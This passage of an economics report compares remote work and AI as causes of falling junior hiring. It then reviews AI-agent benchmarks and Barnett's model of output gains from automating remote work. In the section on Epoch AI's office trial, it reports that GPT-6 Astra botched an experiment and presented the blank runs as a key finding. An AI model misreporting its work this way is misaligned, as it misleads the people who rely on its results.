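Lambert and Schindler used two sets of records from the four countries, covering 2017 to 2025. One contains 243 million new hires, compiled from online résumés, mostly on LinkedIn, and the other contains 407 million job advertisements. They counted a hire as junior if the position was in the bottom two of seven seniority levels, and an advertisement as open to beginners if it required no more than three years' experience.

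They use a difference-in-differences method, with degrees of exposure instead of two groups, to test whether the junior share fell more between 2017–2019 and 2023–2025 in occupations with higher scores. Each score predicts the fall well on its own. By 2025, an occupation two standard deviations higher on either scale had lost about 5 points more of its junior share. Two standard deviations is roughly the distance between construction carpenters and financial analysts on the remote-work scale, so for financial analysts the extra loss means that about one in every 20 new hires was senior instead of junior.

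When both scores were entered together, the remote-work effect stayed and the AI effect mostly went away. The table gives the change in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure, averaged over 2023 to 2025.

| Outcome | Remote work alone | Remote work, allowing for AI | AI alone | AI, allowing for remote work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires, by state and occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
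| Junior share of hires, by firm and occupation group | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45 |
| Advertisements open to beginners, by state and occupation | −1.06 | −1.24 | −0.56 | +0.27 |
| Advertisements open to beginners, by firm and occupation group | −1.10 | −1.15 | −0.80 | +0.06 |

A rough calculation shows why the AI effect shrinks. An occupation that scores one standard deviation higher for AI scores, on average, 0.71 standard deviations higher for remote work. If remote work caused the whole decline in the first row, AI would still appear to lower the junior share by 0.71 × 1.69, or 1.2 points, because it affects many of the same jobs. That would account for most of the 1.34-point estimate for AI alone. If AI caused the whole decline instead, remote work would appear to lower the share by 0.71 × 1.34, or about 0.95 points, well below its estimate of 1.69.

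One objection is that the remote-work measure records what employers did, while the AI score records a language model's guesses. When a regression includes two overlapping measures, it tends to understate the effect of the less accurate one. In simulations by Lambert and Schindler, the AI score had to contain as much random noise as signal before their method wrongly attributed the fall in hiring to remote work in even 5% of trials. The score may be almost that noisy, since in a comparison by Dominski and colleagues it accounted for 54% of the differences between occupations in how many workers say they use AI. But even with that much noise, the error was rare in the simulations.

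Systematic errors in the AI score would be harder to dismiss than random ones. The score dates from March 2023, and firms may since have used AI quite differently from what it predicts. The comparison also depends on how remote work is measured. Lambert and Schindler tried 24 combinations of measures, outcomes and levels of detail, and remote work had a larger effect than AI exposure in 22. In both exceptions, they had replaced the record of job advertisements with Dingel and Neiman's rule, which, like the AI scores, is a prediction.

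### Costlier supervision and slower learning

Lambert and Schindler explain the effect with a model in which hiring a junior is partly an investment. The junior takes up some of a senior colleague's time now and may become a senior later. The value of a junior to the firm is:

value of a junior = (s + λ × value of a senior) ÷ (r + λ + δ)

s is the value of a junior's yearly output minus pay and the cost of supervision, λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, r is the interest rate, and δ is the rate at which juniors leave. Suppose a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm and a junior only just covers these costs, so s is zero. With λ at 0.25, r at 0.05 and δ at 0.20, the junior is worth $50,000.

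If the team goes remote and juniors take five years to become seniors instead of four, λ drops to 0.20 and the junior's value to about $44,000. If each junior also needs $5,000 more of supervision a year, the value drops to about $33,000. In the model, firms hire juniors in proportion to their value, so this firm would hire a third fewer juniors. The proximity study of software engineers supports both assumptions, since new engineers got less feedback when they sat apart from their teams.

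The model also predicts a wider gap between senior and junior starting pay. Lambert and Schindler find that the gap widened in occupations with more remote work, but not in those with more AI exposure.

They then replaced the remote-work scores with a record of which firms had offered remote jobs in 2021 and 2022. They compared firms whose mix of occupations gave them similar exposure to both remote work and AI. The junior share of hires fell by about 1 percentage point more at firms that had offered remote work. For advertisements, the estimates range from 0.7 to 1 percentage point, but these are probably too high because the two groups of firms were already diverging before the pandemic.

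The same test can't be run for AI, because nobody has a record of AI adoption on the same scale. This matters because Schubert found that remote work seems to have led firms to seek AI skills sooner. If the remote firms also adopted AI earlier, some of the effect that Lambert and Schindler attribute to remote work may have come from AI.

The online retailer in the proximity study provides better evidence for the training explanation. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) report in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a brief for the New York Fed, that the retailer returned to hiring young workers when its offices reopened but kept choosing experienced people for teams spread across several places. Both kinds of team belonged to the same company at the same time and presumably had access to the same AI tools, so AI can't easily explain the difference.

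### Young workers on company payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

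Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers had no comparable gap. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people into the exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them.

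The 19% figure does not account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested remote work as an explanation using a related estimate, which compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth at firms they could follow from 2018.

| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points |
| Dingel and Neiman's classification | 17 points |
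| Remote offers in job advertisements | 15 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points |
| Remote offers, graduates and interest rates together | 8 points (not statistically significant) |

Remote work therefore explains little of the gap, but education explains about half of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two possible explanations. Graduates may have had troubles unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or AI may be best at what people learn in formal education, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect. Education is also correlated with remote work, since employers offer remote work far more often in jobs that ask for a degree.

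We can avoid some of this overlap by comparing only jobs that Dingel and Neiman's rule classes as impossible to do from home. Some of them, such as bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, have high AI exposure. Within this group too, employment of young workers grew more slowly in the more exposed jobs, which remote work can't easily explain. But the rule misclassifies some jobs. Many bookkeepers, for example, do work from home.

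Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge more readily than tacit knowledge. They measured an occupation's use of codified knowledge mainly by the education it requires, and its use of tacit knowledge mainly by the experience and on-the-job training it requires. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in occupations that use more codified knowledge, and faster for experienced workers in occupations that use more tacit knowledge. Only the result for tacit knowledge remained significant after adjusting for education.

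This contrast fits their account of AI, but it fits the training explanation almost as well. If remote work makes tacit knowledge harder to pass on, firms have more reason to hire people who already have it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated occupations by how people use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly had Claude do the task for them, but not in those where they mostly used it for help. They argue that remote work would not produce this pattern. Gallacher's result weakens this argument somewhat, because if remote jobs also tend to be less complementary to AI, remote work could have reduced young workers' employment more in the occupations where people mostly have Claude do the task.

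### A national survey

ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP's payroll data with a national census survey for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The study by Dominski and colleagues is a useful check because it uses the government's monthly labour survey, which represents the whole country and runs to June 2026.

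Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8% for each standard deviation rise in its AI exposure. One standard deviation is roughly the difference in exposure between an average clerical job and an average computing job. There was no clear change for older workers, and no similar fall among young workers between 2018–2019 and 2021–2022.

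Since October 2022 the survey has also asked people whether they worked from home in the past week. When Dominski and colleagues allowed for changes in remote work since 2023, the 8% fall barely changed. When they also allowed for how common remote work already was, the fall shrank to between 4% and 6%, and in some versions it was no longer statistically significant. Remote work accounted for more of the fall here than in the payroll data, but much less than Lambert and Schindler found.

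The fall was about 9% among young people without a degree and too small to measure reliably among young graduates. Customer service representatives accounted for about a quarter of it, and computing and mathematical jobs for 2%. This pattern fits poorly with both the remote-work and AI explanations, since programmers rank near the top for both remote work and exposure to AI.

On balance, though, the disappearance of clerical jobs for young non-graduates is harder to explain by remote work. Employers seldom offer remote days in jobs that don't require a degree, so the cost of training people remotely is unlikely to be the reason. Call centres are an exception, because much of that work did move home. Lambert and Schindler's estimate of the remote-work effect on the junior share of hires also depends partly on clerical jobs, and drops from 1.42 points to 1.11 without them.

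### Unemployment and starting pay

The case that remote work reduced entry-level hiring is stronger for graduates. Emanuel and colleagues found that unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, while among older graduates it fell from 1.9% to 1.8%. The increase came from occupations that people can do remotely, where young graduates' unemployment rose by almost 1 percentage point. In other occupations, the gap between young and older graduates widened in 2020 but soon closed.

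From this they estimate that remote work explains 64% of the increase among young graduates. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it attributes the whole difference between the two kinds of occupation to remote work. They say the pattern persists when they hold AI exposure constant, but the brief gives no figure for that check. The estimate also stops in 2024, before most firms could use AI agents.

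Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, used timing to separate the two causes. Remote work spread about three years before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots can't have caused any problems beginners had in between. According to the university, his 2026 working paper finds that people who started work after 2020 in occupations where remote work is common earned about 2% less a year than other new workers. It finds no consistent loss in occupations exposed to AI.

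Mask offers several reasons for caution. New workers may accept lower pay because working at home saves them money, and the same people may have learned less while their schools were closed. The first reason could easily explain the lower pay by itself, given the survey evidence that a typical worker would give up about 6% of salary for some remote days. A small loss of pay also differs from a shortage of jobs, and in the payroll data the gap for young workers appeared in employment and hardly at all in base pay.

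### Why the results differ

| Study | Outcome | Data end | Before November 2022 | Result when allowing for both causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Schindler | Junior share of hires and advertisements | 2025 | Dip in 2020 and 2021 | Remote-work effect stays, AI effect shrinks |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Number of workers aged 22 to 25 | June 2026 | Exposed jobs gained ground, then lost it | Most of the AI gap stays |
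| Dominski and colleagues | Number of workers under 30 | June 2026 | No relative fall | At least half of the AI gap stays |
| Emanuel and colleagues | Unemployment of graduates under 29 | 2025 | Rise from 2020 in remote jobs | Remote-work pattern stays |
| Mask | Pay of new workers | Mid-2026 | Lower pay in remote jobs after 2020 | No consistent AI effect |

Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure different outcomes. The junior share of hiring can fall even when firms hire as many juniors as before. If a firm that hires 60 juniors and 40 seniors a year starts hiring 50 seniors, the junior share drops from 60% to about 55%. Hiring also changes faster than employment. If 20 of a firm's 100 young workers leave each year and it hires 18 replacements instead of the usual 20, it still has 98 young workers a year later. A fall in hiring that began in 2022 might therefore not be obvious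 in employment figures until a few years later.

Differences in the data also matter. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after they allowed for remote work. But they had to define juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used job titles and work histories from résumés, which would count a 40-year-old who retrains as a programmer as junior.

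The period before ChatGPT is the hardest to interpret. In Forked Lightning, Deming reads Lambert and Schindler's chart as showing that the junior share was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Lambert and Schindler describe a dip in 2020 and 2021, then a sharper break from late 2022. In the payroll data, young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020, because office jobs survived the lockdowns better, and lost that advantage by November 2022. They have since lost about 17 more points, which a simple return to normal would not explain.

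The timing of the decline after 2022 points more strongly to AI in the later years. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that once they allowed for each firm's overall hiring, the decline became significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably contributed to the earlier part. In their later summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they warn that these firm-level estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Dominski and colleagues find a fall of 3% to 5% in comparisons that end in 2025 and about 8% in those that end in 2026. Remote work jumped in 2020 and has settled at about a quarter of US workdays, so it is a poor explanation for losses that are still growing, even allowing for the delay between hiring and employment.

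Remote work most likely caused more of the early fall in hiring, especially of graduates, and AI more of the fall since 2024, especially in clerical work. Lambert and Schindler say that their results don't rule out strong effects of AI, and their data end before the largest falls in the other two datasets.

### First remote work, then AI

Deming thinks the two causes acted in sequence, so it is a mistake to ask which is to blame. An entry-level office job used to combine routine work with an apprenticeship. Firms paid for the training up front and recovered the cost later. In 2019 the consulting firm Deloitte trained nearly 10,000 graduates through a $300 million programme, even though new graduates knew little that was immediately useful to the firm.

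Remote work made on-the-job training of junior office workers more expensive. It also let firms hire experienced people who lived far away instead. More than 12% of new hires today live more than 50 miles from their workplace, compared with fewer than 4% of workers before the pandemic. AI then became a cheap substitute for trainees' routine work, which had helped cover the cost of training them.

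The example of the $50,000 junior shows how remote work and AI can combine. Remote work lowered that junior's value to about $33,000. If AI instead reduces the value of the junior's routine work by $10,000 a year and nobody works remotely, the junior is worth $30,000. With both changes, the value is about $11,000. If recruiting a junior and getting them started costs $20,000, the firm would keep hiring after either change alone but stop after both. The fall in hiring could not then be divided into a part due to remote work and a part due to AI.

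Deming also doubts that AI is naturally biased against the young. That would require software able to replace juniors but not their managers, and this stage won't last if AI keeps improving. If AI is replacing juniors, the fall in junior hiring would then be an early sign of automation that later reaches senior jobs. If the problem is mostly training, senior jobs are safer for now, but firms will eventually run short of people to fill them.

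### Data that could separate them

Lambert and Schindler want records of when individual firms adopted AI for reasons largely unrelated to remote work. The most informative firms would be those that adopted AI but kept everyone in the office, and those that stayed remote but used little AI. If junior hiring fell only in the first group, AI would be the likelier cause. If it fell only in the second, remote work would be. If it fell mainly at firms that did both, Deming would be right.

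Some economists have begun to study AI adoption directly. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger identified American firms that advertised for people to introduce generative AI, and found that junior employment at those firms fell soon afterwards because they slowed hiring. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Neither result is decisive, because firms that adopt AI may have been planning to hire fewer beginners anyway, and the Danish data cover a period when the technology was much weaker.

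Return-to-office orders are another way to test whether remote training is the main obstacle to hiring beginners. If it is, firms that bring whole teams back together should start hiring beginners again, as the online retailer did. If they don't, the training explanation will look much weaker.

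## Testing AI agents on work that is already remote

Hiring data are only indirect evidence of what AI can do. A more direct test is to give AI agents work that people already do entirely online and see whether a client would accept the results. This work doesn't require physical presence, so if software can do remote work, the agents should do well.

### 240 freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built such a test for *Remote Labor Index* (2025), using projects that freelancers had finished, mostly for paying clients. The researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. They recruited 358 people from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After checking the samples and adding projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects.

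Each project has a brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished result. One project is to make five short animations of a new pair of earbuds. Another is to produce three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for a flat, and a third is to build a browser game in which players merge falling objects.

The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. The freelancers reported these figures themselves, but the average time matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs.

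The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Video, 3D modelling, graphic design, games, audio and architecture are among the largest. The projects include some data entry, translation and contract law, but no bookkeeping or customer service. The index therefore covers remote work broadly but includes little of the office work that moved home in 2020.

To score an agent, three evaluators compare its result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The agent's score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects it completes at least as well as the professional did. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a checklist for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes a test by Upwork that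 does use checklists. Upwork freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each of 322 completed jobs.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judged well, because almost all the work failed. Two people who each accepted 3% of the results at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers provided better evidence by re-examining every result the evaluators had accepted and checking a random sample of 50 projects, in which they found no acceptable work that the evaluators had rejected. A sample of that size could still miss an error rate of up to about 6%, so an agent that scored 2.5% might have deserved 8%.

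### From 2.5% to 41.3%

At launch, the best agent, Manus, completed about six projects acceptably. They were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so Manus did better on cheap projects than on expensive ones. The 2026 scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Agent | Scores published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
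| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Many of the failures in 2025 were crude. Nearly 18% of the results included corrupt or empty files, and 36% were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief required eight minutes. Some agents produced childlike drawings made of basic shapes. Others produced several views of a house that looked like different houses, or floor plans that did not match the client's sketch. The most common complaint was poor quality, which applied to 46% of the results. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of these failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking required looking at a building or playing a game.

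The agents did best at audio and image tasks. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and designed advertisements. They also wrote acceptable reports and code for interactive charts.

AI agents' score on the projects rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, though the projects were just as remote at both dates. The first three steps of the argument from remote work to automation held throughout, and only the fourth, ability, changed. This supports the argument's claim that ability was what had been missing. But an employer who knew only that a project could be done on a laptop could not have told when software would be able to do it.

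Some of the latest jump may be specific to the kinds of work in the index. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for design, and mentions 3D worlds, animations and educational videos with sound, which are similar to the projects that agents failed in 2025. Fable 5.2's automation rate on the freelance projects was almost twice Opus 5.5's, but on AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 met 66% of the requirements and Opus 5.5 met 61%. So a doubling on the Remote Labor Index doesn't necessarily mean that a model can do twice as much of the work in an accounts department.

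Even so, the rise in the success rate makes it more worthwhile to try an agent first. The evaluators in 2025 took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a result. At a success rate of 2.5%, a client would have to check an average of 40 results to find an acceptable one, which would take 7.6 hours. At 41.3%, checking would take about 28 minutes per acceptable result, while a professional takes a median of 11.5 hours to do the work. A real client would need longer to check, because the evaluators had the professional's version beside them and because faults in better work are harder to spot. Running the agents cost little in 2025, at $2.34 a project, but the best models are not always worth their price. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think many tasks already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2.

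### Why GDPval gave a different picture

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark also compares AI's work with a professional's, but AI did far better on it in 2025. According to Towards AI's *TAI #183*, GPT-5 matched or beat human experts on 38.8% of GDPval's tasks. The same model scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

Both tests measure whether the model did at least as well as a person, so the gap in results must come mostly from the tasks. GDPval's tasks are well specified and typically end in a document. Mazeika and colleagues describe them as work that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. Language models were already good at this work. Many of the freelance projects require an animation or a building plan, and a professional look that is hard to define in a brief.

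The freelance projects are also more than twice as long on average, and one bad part can make a whole project unacceptable. Suppose a project consisted of four tasks like those in GDPval, and the client would accept it only if all four were good enough. If GPT-5 had an independent 38.8% chance of succeeding at each task, it would complete 2.3% of such projects (0.388⁴). The real tasks aren't independent, but length alone could explain much of the difference.

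The choice of tasks widened the gap further. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, a sensible choice for a test meant to track improvement. GDPval, by contrast, concentrates on the sort of work that suits language models. As a result, neither 2.5% nor 38.8% is an estimate of how much remote work AI could do in 2025.

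GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, raised the GDPval figure to 70.9%, and a more expensive version reached 74.1%. A GDPval task involves no staff to manage and ends when the model submits its file, so Towards AI was misleading when it concluded that AI had gone from a "skilled intern" to a "senior manager" for many knowledge tasks. Epoch AI reviewed such benchmarks in February 2026 and judged that progress on them would go along with economic usefulness, but that the tasks were "too self-contained to indicate full automation".

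### Epoch AI's own office tasks

Epoch AI then tested AI on its own staff's work, which is closer to an office job. In an earlier trial, its researcher Anson Ho had given AI tasks from his work, and it had failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced a larger trial in *The Epoch Brief* in October, with six models and 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as the staff do, and Epoch marked their work against the requirements it sets for employees.

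The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work. The unmet requirements may be the hard ones, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have missed the error. In another task, Fable 5.1 crammed far too much into its graphic, despite having many examples of Epoch's style to follow. The models did better where the task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis, than where they had to infer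 a pattern from examples or use judgement.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six newer models. None met the standard for employees on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

These results need some discounting. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and the organization now partly automates that step. The finding that no model passed any task therefore leaves out a task that models could pass. The trial also covers only one small research organization, whose staff were judging whether software could replace them. That may have led some to grade strictly, though people who study AI progress for a living might be equally inclined to see progress. The specific errors are more persuasive than the averages because anyone can recognize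 a mistake like treating a botched experiment as a discovery.

### Which tasks AI can practise

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) examines such differences among screen-based tasks. Most AI exposure scores describe current models, but this study examines which tasks developers could train models to do through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and adjusts towards whatever scored well. Developers therefore need somewhere for the model to practise and a reliable way to score its attempts.

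The researchers had a language model examine 17,951 tasks from O*NET. Tasks that require a body, such as laying stone or washing dishes, get zero. The model rates every other task from 1 to 10 on eight questions, including whether someone can verify the result, whether a computer can simulate the setting cheaply, how much one instance differs from the next and how soon feedback arrives. The score is:

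feasibility = (average rating − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

A task with an average rating of 5.5 scores 50. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with more weight on the more important tasks.

43.9% of tasks fail the physical test, which leaves 56% that people could do mainly by digital means. Barnett asked a stricter question, whether people could do the whole task from home, and found only about 34%. The share of work that counts as remote therefore depends heavily on the wording of the question.

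Data entry keyers have the highest score, at 76, followed by proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Travel agents score 72 and tax preparers 71. Dingel and Neiman's rule classes both as impossible to do from home, so an employer who used their list of jobs that can be done from home to find those most at risk from software would miss two of the ten highest-scoring jobs.

Jobs in computing average 56, and those in business and finance 50. Some of the shortfall comes from physical tasks, but much of it comes from non-physical work. Proofreaders and editors both read text on a screen all day, for example. A proofreader checks the text against a standard, so a developer can plant errors in a page and count how many the model finds, but an editor judges whether a chapter is dull, and two good editors may disagree. Editors, physicists and writers are among the occupations whose digital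 tasks have high AI exposure but low feasibility for this kind of training. AI can save them all time, but it is hard to check automatically whether the result is good.

Control room workers, such as power plant operators and air traffic controllers, produce little text, so their jobs get low scores for exposure to language models. But much of their work is easy to simulate and score, because they watch instruments, choose from a limited set of actions and soon see the result. They have to work on site, but that is weak evidence about whether software could learn what they do at the controls.

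Across all tasks, the feasibility index has a correlation of 0.85 with an exposure score that Eloundou and her co-authors based on human ratings. Among tasks that pass the physical test, the correlation is −0.10. The overall correlation is high almost entirely because both measures give low scores to physical tasks such as laying a roof. The high correlation between remote work and AI exposure across occupations has the same weakness.

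Feasibility is highest for mid-level staff, at 43, compared with 37 for entry-level workers and 34 for executives. The entry-level average includes many kitchen and cleaning jobs that score close to zero, so it is a poor guide to junior office work. It is therefore a weak test of whether training of this kind drove the fall in junior hiring, in which case one would expect beginners to be the most exposed.

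The index is a prediction, and nobody has yet checked it against what firms automate. When the researchers repeated the exercise with two other language models, the occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with the originals, but models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. The Remote Labor Index offers a partial check, with mixed results. Agents in 2025 often failed because they couldn't verify their own work, which fits the prediction's emphasis on verification. Yet musicians get a low feasibility score because taste is subjective, while audio was one of the fields where those agents did best. Models can learn to make music from existing recordings, without training on scored attempts, so a low feasibility score is weak evidence that a job is safe from automation.

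### What a freelance project leaves out

A client who posts a project on Upwork has already done part of the work of automating it by separating it from the firm's other work, writing down what a stranger needs to know and deciding what the finished result should be. Mazeika and colleagues went further, keeping only projects whose brief and files contained everything necessary and excluding work that needs a team or contact with the client. They acknowledge that an agent could score 100% and still do worse than people at the excluded kinds of work.

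In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the management scholar Ethan Mollick calls the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. Some of what the model lacks can also matter in a job done entirely on a screen.

One such thing is knowledge of the firm. A freelancer preparing a budget from a client's spreadsheet can take the figures as given, but a payroll clerk who knows that one department's December figures are always wrong would query them. Epoch's style is a mild example, since the models had samples of it and still got it wrong. Developers are looking for ways to teach models such things. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a report that Meta has begun recording its employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to train agents. But they note that building an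 environment for training a model on a task is a fixed cost, which pays off only if people do the task often enough. Payroll in general is easily common enough, but one department's habits may not be, in which case a model will have to learn them on the job or from the firm's records.

Instructions also change during office work. The researchers told agents on the Remote Labor Index not to ask questions, and the brief stayed the same throughout. In an office, a manager may change the deadline partway through the day, and a colleague may mention later that the client has dropped half the order. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in which duties shift during a simulated nine-hour day and the agent has to follow the organization's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13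 models stayed below 20%. The best result is stronger than the headline implies, and it suggests that changing instructions are no longer a general barrier, though they still make agents less reliable. If each day's outcome were independent, an agent that completed 70% of its days would get through a five-day week without a failure about one time in six.

Responsibility over months is the hardest of these to test. Mazeika and colleagues left out open-ended contracts and work such as search-engine optimization, where the client has to wait to see whether it succeeded. Much of an accountant's value lies in such work. Someone who decides in January how to record an unusual contract may have to defend the decision to an auditor in the autumn, notice if the contract changes in the meantime, and correct the accounts if the decision was wrong. An evaluator with 20 minutes and a finished file can't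 judge any of this. A six-month trial could test it, but the time horizons METR measures double about every 3.6 months, so newer models would overtake the one on trial before it ended. Evidence on long-running responsibility will probably have to come from firms that give agents such work and record what goes wrong.

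## Estimating what automating all remote work would do to the economy

AI agents still fail at much of the work that people do on a computer. In an article for Epoch AI, which also produced the count of remote tasks, Matthew Barnett estimated how much larger the US economy would become if AI could do all of this work. The article makes the most explicit use of pandemic data to forecast AI's effects. Barnett treats the fall in output in 2020 as a measure of how well remote work can replace in-person work. Because the fall was fairly small, he concludes that automating all remote work would at least double US output, and would more likely multiply it by ten or more.

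### The elasticity of substitution

Barnett's forecast depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another when their relative price changes. Suppose a bank serves customers through phone staff at home and counter staff in its branches. If phone staff become 10% cheaper relative to counter staff, and the bank responds by employing 20% more phone staff per counter worker, the elasticity is about 2. If a hotel's booking staff became cheaper relative to its cleaners, it would still need the cleaners to prepare rooms, so it would keep almost the same mix of staff, and its elasticity is close to 0.

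An input that gets cheaper takes a growing share of total spending when the elasticity is above 1, and a shrinking share when it is below 1. Barnett gives a historical example of each. Power looms made cloth much cheaper, and textiles became a larger part of the British economy. Machines made farming far more productive, but there was a limit to how much more food people wanted, and farming is now 1% to 2% of US output. He asks which example automated remote work would resemble.

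### The model and its results

Barnett combines the two kinds of work in a standard formula:

Y = A[aR^p + (1 − a)N^p]^(1/p)

Y is output, R is remote labour, N is in-person labour and A is the level of technology. The weight on remote work, a, is 0.34, from his estimate that 34% of tasks are remote. The elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person labour is 1/(1 − p). Automation greatly increases R, because a firm can run as many copies of an AI worker as its computers allow.

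If A, R and N all start at 1, output also starts at 1. An elasticity of 0.5 makes p equal to −1, and the formula becomes:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

As R grows without limit, 0.34/R approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its starting level. Barnett also assumes that half of the displaced workers move to in-person tasks. If 34 of every 100 workers did remote tasks, 17 of them would join the other 66, which raises N to 83/66, or 1.26. Output then approaches about 1.9 times its starting level, the doubling in his pessimistic scenario.

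In his optimistic scenario the elasticity is 10, so p is 0.9. With 1,000 times the remote labour, output is (0.34 × 1,000^0.9 + 0.66)^(1/0.9), or about 300 times its starting level, even if nobody changes jobs. The table gives results for other elasticities, also holding in-person labour constant.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the remote labour | Output with 1,000 times | Output with unlimited remote labour |
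|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 42 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 10 | No limit |
| 3 | 23 | 204 | No limit |
| 10 | 31 | 303 | No limit |

The elasticity matters much less above about 3 than below it. With 1,000 times the remote labour, lowering the elasticity from 10 to 3 cuts output by a third, while lowering it from 3 to 0.5 cuts it by more than 99%. Barnett's value of 10 could therefore be much too high, and Barnett could still be right that output would grow more than tenfold, as long as the true elasticity is at least about 1.

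He thinks an increase of this size would take tens of billions of digital workers. He estimates that ten billion of them would need about 250 million H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, and thinks the world could have that much computing power in the early 2030s. Annual growth would exceed 7% if output doubled within a decade, and 25% if it rose tenfold in that time.

Barnett assumes that AI can do every remote task and that firms use it everywhere, so his model can't be used to predict when any of this would happen. It also leaves out machines, buildings and land, which could become scarce long before output had grown 300-fold. On the other hand, he doesn't account for AI speeding up research and so raising A, which would make his estimates too low.

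An elasticity of 10 looks doubtful for changes this large because of what the model implies about pay. At that elasticity, output grows 300-fold, but the pay of in-person workers rises by only about 77%. At an elasticity of 0.5, their pay more than doubles even though output grows by only half. For pay to rise so little in a country 300 times richer, people would have to find more digital output almost as satisfying as the work of nurses, cooks and builders.

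### How Barnett reads 2020

Barnett starts from the pandemic, when roughly a third of US workers switched to working from home and output fell by 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. If the economy needed remote and in-person work in nearly fixed proportions, output should have fallen much further when so many people switched from one to the other.

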